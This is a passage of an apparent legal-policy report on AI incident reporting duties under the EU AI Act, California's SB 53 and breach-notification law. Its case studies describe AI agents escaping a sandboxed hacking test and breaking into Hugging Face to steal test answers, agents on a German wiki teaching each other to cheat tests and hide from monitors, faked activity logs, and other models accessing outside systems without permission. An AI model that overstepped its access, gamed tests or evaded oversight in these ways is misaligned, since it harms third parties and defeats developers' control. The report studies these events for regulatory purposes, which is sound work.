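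The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the form's fields as following Commitment 9. The firm act legal notes that the Commission has said filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure companies when they deal with the AI Office, but it doesn't prevent an injured person from suing. The firm also points out that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which is awkward when a company may have to file a new report every month.

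### Who signed, and what binds the others

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which includes Commitment 9. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company that does not sign the Code must still obey Article 55, but can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Such a company has no fixed reporting deadline. The AI Office could argue that a delay much longer than the Code's deadlines is "undue", but the company could reply that it never accepted those deadlines and that the Act does not contain them.

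The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states in its preamble that following a code of practice does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. Some early accounts, including one by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had said that it would. A signatory can rely on the Code as evidence, but the AI Office may still conclude that it broke Article 55. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is not automatically a breach of the Act, since the Commission would have to show that the delay was undue.

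### Models used only inside the company

The Act is least clear about models that a developer has not released. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, explains that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and Article 2(8) excludes such work from the Act's scope. On this reading, a developer whose unreleased model caused serious harm during a test would not have to report it under Article 55.

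But the preamble supports the opposite reading. Under *Recital 115*, published on ai-act-law.eu, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Commitment 9 similarly covers "the entire model lifecycle", and the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. The case for reporting is therefore stronger when the incident involves an internal version of a model that the company already sells than when it involves an entirely new model.

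Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which remains within the Act. The Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition probably does not cover an agent that leaves a simulated environment by accident. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the 2026 incidents of this kind at OpenAI and Anthropic.

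### Powers to stop a harm, and fines

Unlike California's Office of Emergency Services, the European Commission can intervene directly. It can demand documents and information from a provider and evaluate the model itself. Article 93 then allows it to request three kinds of measures:

1. Steps to comply with the general duties on documentation, copyright and representation in the EU, which are in Articles 53 and 54.
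2. Measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.
3. Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first power does not mention Article 55, so the Commission cannot use it simply to demand a missing incident report. But it can demand the underlying information and fine the provider for failing to report. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 93 sets no timetable for these steps, and an evaluation could take a long time while the harm continues.

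The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, ignoring a requested measure or supplying misleading information. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. When setting the amount, the Commission must take into account the commitments the company made in the Code.

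These powers started a year after the duty. The rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, except Article 101, which contains the fines, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission could demand information, impose fines and order recalls from 2 August 2026. In October it sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

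The amending law of July 2026 gave the AI Office further powers over AI systems, as distinct from models. With some exceptions, these powers apply when one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses, as with many chatbots. Officials can inspect premises, order a company to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover until it takes the corrective action they have ordered. A regulator trying to stop a continuing harm may therefore find it easier to act against a developer's chatbot than against the underlying model.

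### The separate duty for high-risk systems

*Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national product-safety regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. Unlike Article 55, it sets deadlines in the law itself. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. The provider can file an incomplete report first to meet the deadline.

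A frontier developer could have to report under both articles if it sells a high-risk system built on its own model. Under the 2026 amendments, providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises report to it, and it passes the information to a national authority.

The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. Under the draft guidance, such alterations include software updates and changes to log files. This rule protects evidence, but an engineer may have to contact a regulator before installing an urgent repair. The authority can order measures, including a recall, within seven days of receiving a report. Latham & Watkins gives the maximum fine for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

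It is unclear whether anyone owes an Article 73 report yet. The 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as employment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73, however, is in Chapter IX. The law firm White & Case confirms in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the postponement is limited to Chapter III, and Pustozerova and colleagues give 2 August 2026 as Article 73's start date.

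But the postponed part of Chapter III includes the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Article 73 is therefore in force, but no system yet legally counts as high-risk. A company whose recruitment software caused a serious incident in early 2027 could argue that its product was not yet a high-risk system and that it had nothing to report.

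## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and on a German wiki

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced that its models were responsible the day after it linked them to the breach. Earlier that year, other OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German wiki to leave each other messages, which OpenAI did not disclose publicly until Reuters reported it in September. California's SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report either event. The case that EU law required a report is much stronger for the Hugging Face breach than for the wiki takeover.

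### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off safeguards that the public versions have, to measure the models' full ability. It had also confined the agents to an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access, but they got out. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them, although nobody had told them to.

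Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest came from agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already sold to customers. Around 1,200 agents found the message board they used to coordinate, and 700 took part in the attack, according to Brandon Pho's article for Mission Local.

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and its shorter accompanying account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

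| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and finds that agents have taken administrator control of an internal service |
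| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity starts a new investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
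| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained production credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. Nobody was physically hurt, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

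### Testing the intrusion against SB 53

Later in July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the facts then known with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. It concluded that three did not apply and that the fourth was doubtful.

**Access to model weights.** This category requires a death or bodily injury, so it doesn't apply.

OpenAI lost control of its agents for several days, but SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it kills or physically injures someone.

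**A catastrophic risk that comes true.** The intrusion was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, as the law's definition requires, but the damage was far below $1 billion. Even the broader reading of this category requires showing that the agents foreseeably threatened catastrophic harm, and an intrusion involving test answers on a model-hosting site falls far short of that.

**Deception of the developer.** This category has three elements, and an incident must meet all of them.

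1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena point out that they may simply have used every means available, and that in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. Later evidence makes this element easier to meet. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.
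2. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, not deception, so this element is arguably met.
3. The episode must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because most improvements in a model raise its capacity for harm to some extent, and this incident was far removed from mass injury. OpenAI's own later description points the other way. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" and described the agents' abilities as a critical shift in the security landscape.

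A company could reasonably have decided either way. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a company to settle these disputed questions before it reports, even though reports are meant to provide the information that would settle them. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so the same doubts will arise there.

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that the incident "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that the legislature never meant it to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is a fair description of the statute, but this incident differed from an ordinary breach at an AI company because the developer's own model was the attacker.

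Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because several of its provisions could have led to a report. In July he had still told KQED that SB 53 was a strong law. SB 1047's required shutdown mechanism would have helped only once OpenAI realised it needed to shut something down, and the bill's yearly audits could easily have missed agents that were inside Hugging Face for three days. However, an auditor might have questioned how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings.

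### When OpenAI discovered the incident

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but does not define discovery. For the break-in itself, 20 July is the most defensible discovery date, because OpenAI says that nothing about the previous day's alert pointed to Hugging Face. Counting from 20 July, the deadline was 4 August if the incident was reportable.

The break-in had not yet happened in May or on 5 July, so OpenAI could not have discovered it then, but its staff may have seen separate incidents on those dates with their own deadlines. By 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service and that the service contained an unauthorised user account. That looks like an attempt to subvert the developer's controls, although it may not have been deceptive.

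The legal date of discovery is harder to fix for the late-May observation because knowledge was divided inside the company. According to OpenAI, one team saw the message board and the unauthorised internet access, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI made its first discovery in May if an incident counts as discovered once any employee sees it, but in July if a responsible manager must understand what has happened. The second rule would give companies more time to report when their teams don't share information.

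OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. No independent account establishes who knew what. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's invitation, but their review covered only 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reported that the two groups had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI investigated or repaired the failure.

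An earlier duty to report would have made a practical difference only with a short deadline. A 15-day deadline starting on 5 July would have expired on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. The EU Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. If the events of 5 July counted as such a breach, a report was due by 10 July, the day before agents began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems. Even then, the European Commission could only have asked questions, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August.

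### Whether EU law required a report

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents of the same kind may not be, partly because of how the Act treats unreleased models and partly because of how it defines a serious incident.

One argument against a duty to report is that the incident involved a research model. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because they apply to models on the market and not to tests before release. He regards the gap as structural, because that is when developers run their most demanding tests.

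But the agents also used GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, points out that Sol was a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. Sol played a smaller part in the break-in, but according to OpenAI's technical report, Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied private data into a public dataset. The Code of Practice treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so it would be a weak defence for OpenAI to say that these agents ran a version without the usual safeguards.

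Without Sol, the duty would depend on how the Act's exclusion for research and testing applies to a test that gets out of control and affects real systems. MLex (2026) reports that this is unclear. A developer that tests only unreleased models would have a much better argument for not reporting than OpenAI had.

The agents' actions may also fall outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. The agents injured nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Harm to property is a closer fit, but the Commission's draft test depends on whether the owner can still use the property for its intended purpose, and Hugging Face can still use code that someone else has copied. A large leak of personal data could infringe fundamental rights, but OpenAI describes the data the agents took as limited.

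The Code fits the event far better because its five-day category expressly includes cyberattacks. If the five days are counted from 20 July, when OpenAI had evidence that its models were involved, the deadline was 25 July.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. The unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. For OpenAI, that would mean by 21 July, well within the Code's time limit. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also lists Hugging Face as an incident that OpenAI reported.

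The notice did not satisfy the AI Office for long. In October, according to Bot Mutiny, the office requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the Commission's new powers.

### What OpenAI did to contain and repair the harm

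Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it about OpenAI's role. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By the time OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's measures therefore consisted mostly of preventing further harm and repairing its own systems.

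| What OpenAI did | Whether SB 53 or the EU AI Act required it |
|---|---|
| Told the maker of the software that agents had exploited (6 July) | No |
| Told Hugging Face (20 July) | No; neither law requires a warning to victims |
| Stopped the tests and cut off their internet access (from 19 July) | No specific duty; the EU duty to mitigate systemic risks may apply to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Removed the accounts agents had created and began rebuilding its systems (from 20 July) | As above |
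| Announced the incident publicly (21 July) | No |
| Informed the AI Office | Probably, under Article 55 |
| Shut down the research model and locked away its weights (23–29 July) | No duty clearly applies to an unreleased model |
| Notified the owners of the other services | No |
| Invited outside experts to review the incident | No |

Other laws may have required some of these steps. SB 53 would also have required any response that OpenAI had specifically promised in its safety framework.

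The shutdown took several attempts. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had stopped all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it halted training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated the model. The next day it found another version from the same family still in light use and shut it down. A developer may not know how many copies of a model are running inside its own company, so a regulator told that a model has been contained has reason to ask how the developer checked.

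### The German wiki

DSEwiki is a German-language site for software developers that anyone can edit. It had received about 20 edits in the decade before OpenAI's agents found it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Over roughly two months in the spring of 2026, agents added about 17,000 posts. They exchanged advice on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them and hiding their behaviour from the people monitoring them. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent left the others directions to a backup page.

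The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, worked this out from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September. Reuters reported the story the same day, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September.

OpenAI has not said when it first knew about the wiki incident. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), officials had learned of it weeks before and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident.

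Nightingale's evidence suggests that some staff may have known even earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the posts and shut the agents down. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but the timing is hard to explain otherwise. Unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

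OpenAI had handled Hugging Face as a conventional security incident. It said it treated the wiki differently because that was a case of misalignment, meaning that a model had acted against its developers' intentions, similar to examples it had published as research. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, because Hugging Face suffered a security breach and the wiki did not.

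This argument has some merit, since the agents did not need to break into a site that anyone may edit, and the site held no secrets to steal. But the classification is based on how the agents got in and leaves out most of what would interest a safety regulator. In both incidents, agents that were supposed to work separately coordinated through a channel their developer had not given them and used somebody else's property to cheat. On the wiki, they also tried to continue after moderators began removing their posts. If OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki activity and understood it before July, they might have recognised the message board at the centre of the Hugging Face incident sooner.

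SB 53 does not clearly require a report of the wiki incident either. Nobody was hurt and nothing valuable was lost, so only the deception category could apply. The wiki incident arguably fits the first element of that category better than the Hugging Face incident, since the agents were teaching each other to avoid human monitoring. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that posts on an abandoned website demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and few companies would volunteer that conclusion.

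### What reached the European Commission

Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the Commission. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* and Nolan both describe this as a report about the wiki, and add that the Commission would not say when it arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

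One possible explanation is that Regnier was referring to the report on Hugging Face. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that, when asked about the wiki, he said only that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI sent a notice that the Commission did not regard as a formal report.

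If OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, its date matters because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" and the agents' activity took place in the spring. A report in September would be hard to defend if staff had known since June. But OpenAI could answer that the wiki was never a serious incident, so no deadline applied. Nothing was stolen, nobody was harmed, and a large number of posts on a disused site does not obviously fit any of the Code's four deadlines. OpenAI could have filed a report voluntarily without conceding that it had to.

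In a third case described by Euractiv, independent researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had filed no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The Act's wording allows this reading, since a failed attempt to exploit a flaw has not led to any of the four listed harms.

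### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In its statement on 5 September, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training, testing or use, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed one, the EU Code, but acknowledged that the Code does not cover misbehaviour that causes neither a breach nor measurable harm.

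In a November 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body. The institute could not establish how the agreement worked in practice, and sharing information among companies does not inform regulators or victims.

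OpenAI soon kept its promise by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September. The framework sets out which examples the company will report, how its disclosure process works and what each report will include. OpenAI released it with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. This process could matter more than the public reports, because the May warning apparently never reached the people responsible for incident response.

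The framework covers incidents like the one on the wiki, which no reporting law clearly covers. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify and can rewrite or abandon it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that expanding existing law would be a more durable way to ensure that the public learns of the next incident, whichever company causes it.

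### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned that silence from other companies did not mean they had none. By mid-September, Meta and Google had also made disclosures.

Anthropic disclosed in the summer that a recent model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October it said that one of its models, which was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, had used the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, writes that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode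 to the government, together with several other unintended actions by its models.

Google announced on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to Google, the model had believed it was acting within the scope of the test.

Meta has also disclosed that its AI gained unauthorised access to another organisation's production systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered neither this incident nor Anthropic's summer incidents.

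The visa applications do not clearly fit any category in SB 53 or the AI Act. A private company's model repeatedly filed false paperwork with a government, but no one was hurt, no data leaked and the website worked as it should. Anthropic appears to have been more forthcoming about the applications than OpenAI was about the wiki, although its October disclosure came about five months after the first ones.

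*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observes that companies now decide for themselves how, when and what to report. A company that discloses ten incidents may therefore have worse models than one that discloses none, or it may look harder for incidents and report more of what it finds. After Anthropic's October announcement, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. The practices that federal agencies published soon afterwards were voluntary.

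### Proposals for wider triggers

Arnold and Llerena want reporting laws to cover the theft of a model or a loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would not stop there, because "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove. Either should be enough to require a report, they argue, but neither should be necessary. The trigger should instead depend on whether an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three kinds of event:

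- something unexpected
- a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking
- a failure of safety or security measures

Under that test, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident, and very probably the wiki incident and the internal compromise of 5 July. Anthropic would have had to report the visa applications. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) similarly defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm. It treats what to report as one of several design choices, along with the system's policy goal and who submits the reports.

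Arnold and Llerena also want more informative reports. California's form would have yielded little more than a date and a short description of the Hugging Face incident. They say officials would need to know, among other things, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether similar events had happened before, how soon the company alerted those affected, whether any harm was continuing, and what would have to change before testing resumed. They would give an agency power to set these requirements by regulation and to investigate when a report is inadequate.

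Others favor stronger requirements for investigation. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation even after a reported incident. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

The main objection to wider reporting triggers is that regulators would receive too many reports and companies would spend too much time writing them. BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, urged the Commission to confine reporting to serious harms, such as those that affect health or disrupt critical infrastructure. It was commenting on the rules for high-risk systems, but the same objection applies to frontier models.

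The objection has some force against Arnold and Llerena's wording. They cite METR's finding that models "routinely" tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If every such attempt counts as a failure of safety measures, developers would have to report thousands of ordinary test results. If routine cheating doesn't count because it is expected, "unexpected" will cover fewer events as models behave worse. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators adjust the list over time and drop well-understood events. This would work only if the regulator had the staff and legal power to keep the list current, and California's legislature removed a power of this kind from SB 53 in 2025 after business groups objected.

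A duty to report could instead apply whenever a developer's model acts on an outside system without the owner's permission. This trigger would require less judgment, because engineers would not have to predict a catastrophe. It would cover Hugging Face, the visa applications and probably the wiki, but not cheating that stays inside a test. It would also not cover the theft of model weights or purely internal failures such as that of 5 July, which would need separate triggers.

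Arnold and Llerena also propose several ways to reduce the burden on companies. Companies could combine less urgent events into periodic reports and remove identifying details. When an urgent report would distract engineers from fixing the problem, the company could send a short notice first and a full account later. Confidentiality rules would protect trade secrets. The law should also set minimum standards for companies' own risk assessments. Otherwise, a duty to report what an assessment finds gives companies a reason to assess less. SB 53's confidential summaries of internal use already have this weakness.

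None of this helps if the developer doesn't notice the incident, and outsiders brought the wiki and RubyGems to public attention. Periodic reporting can also be too slow. The first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems came only six days after the security incident of 5 July, so a quarterly report would have arrived far too late to warn anyone. Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow relaxed deadlines, but they wrote in July, before OpenAI published its timeline.

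## Stolen data, stolen model weights and general breach-notification law

Data-breach laws bind the company that holds the exposed data, so any duties under them fell on Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. These laws apply to an AI developer when an outsider gets into its own systems or those of a supplier that holds data for it. Most of them protect either the people named in a stolen file or the shareholders of the company that lost it. Model weights normally contain no names, so a developer whose most dangerous model is stolen can have to send fewer notices than a shop that loses its customers' card numbers.

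### Personal data in US state law and the GDPR

The United States has no general federal breach-notification statute, so companies follow state and territorial laws. Pillsbury's *California data breach notification requirements* counts 54 jurisdictions with their own rules, and California's are now among the stricter. Since 1 January 2026, a business that owns or licenses personal information has had to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering a breach. It may take longer if the police need the delay, or if it is still determining the scope of the breach and restoring its systems. The California Legislature's *SB 446*, which introduced the deadline, also requires a business that notifies more than 500 residents to send the Attorney General a sample of the notice within 15 days. Five other states have a 30-day deadline, and thirty use wording close to California's older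 standard, "the most expedient time possible".

The duty depends on whether the data is "personal information", a term that is narrower in these statutes than in ordinary speech. California's definition is a list that includes a person's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, medical information or a bank account number with its access code. It also includes an email address together with its password. A name and an email address alone do not qualify.

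The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person. Article 33 requires a company to report a breach of this data to the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the people affected as well, without undue delay. A supplier that handles data on another company's behalf must tell that company, which then deals with the authority. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only where the risk is high.

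Both regimes require limited remedies. The GDPR report must describe what the company has done or plans to do about the breach, and the authority can order further measures. In California, a business that was the source of a breach involving Social Security or driver's licence numbers must give victims a free year of any identity-theft protection it offers.

### Investors, critical infrastructure and products

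Three other laws apply even when a breach involves no personal data. The first, which protects investors, covers companies that file public reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mostly those with listed shares. They must disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. According to Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023), a company must disclose within four business days of finding that the incident is material, and must make that finding "without unreasonable delay". Under the definition in Greenberg Traurig's *SEC finalizes cyber rules for public companies*, an incident is material if a reasonable shareholder would very likely consider it important when deciding whether to invest.

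A company can't postpone the filing just because its investigation is unfinished, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance and Incident Disclosure*. But the US Attorney General can authorise a delay if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. That exception could easily matter if a frontier model were stolen, since the government might not want the thief to know what investigators have found. Item 1.05 doesn't require the company to repair anything.

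The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require a company to notify CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a reportable incident has occurred. It will have to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. These duties are not yet in force because CISA must first define by regulation who and what they cover. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in 2024. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which it sent to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November. Until it takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

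Frontier developers would probably be covered if CISA's final rule resembles its proposal. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) explain in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* that the proposal covers any organisation in sixteen critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business or that meets a criterion specific to its sector. Information technology is one of the sixteen. At public meetings in June 2026, many companies asked CISA to drop the size test. The law firm Wiley notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text under review is not public. If CISA has dropped the test, each developer would have to check the criteria for its sector.

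Under the proposal, an incident is reportable if it causes any of the following:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party

The affected system does not itself have to be critical infrastructure. CIRCIA also protects companies that report. According to Fein and colleagues, reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, companies do not lose legal privilege by reporting, and regulators cannot use a report's contents for enforcement. These protections are close to the safe harbour that Bommasani and colleagues recommended for AI incidents.

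Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software products sold in the EU to report severe security incidents and any flaws in those products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due a month after that notification for an incident, or 14 days after a fix becomes available for a flaw. The reports go to a national computer security response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users, even if no personal data was taken, and where necessary explain how they can protect themselves.

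An AI developer's phone or desktop app is a product under this Act, which also covers the remote computing the app needs to work. The Act mostly does not cover a model that customers can reach only through a website or a programming interface.

### The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's forum

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the design of its technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

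On those facts, OpenAI probably broke no reporting law. No state's list of personal information includes discussions of model design. The messages presumably carried their writers' names, which would be personal data under the GDPR if it applied to those staff, but the breach probably posed little risk to them. OpenAI had no listed shares, and Item 1.05 did not take effect until that December in any case. CIRCIA also had no final rule at the time.

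The executives' reason for silence, that no customer data was stolen, closely matches the statutory test for when notice is required. That test is a poor measure of how much the theft mattered. Technical secrets could have been worth far more to a rival or a foreign government than a list of email addresses, and no outside authority checked OpenAI's belief about who the hacker was while the company kept the matter private.

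### The ChatGPT exposure and the Italian fine

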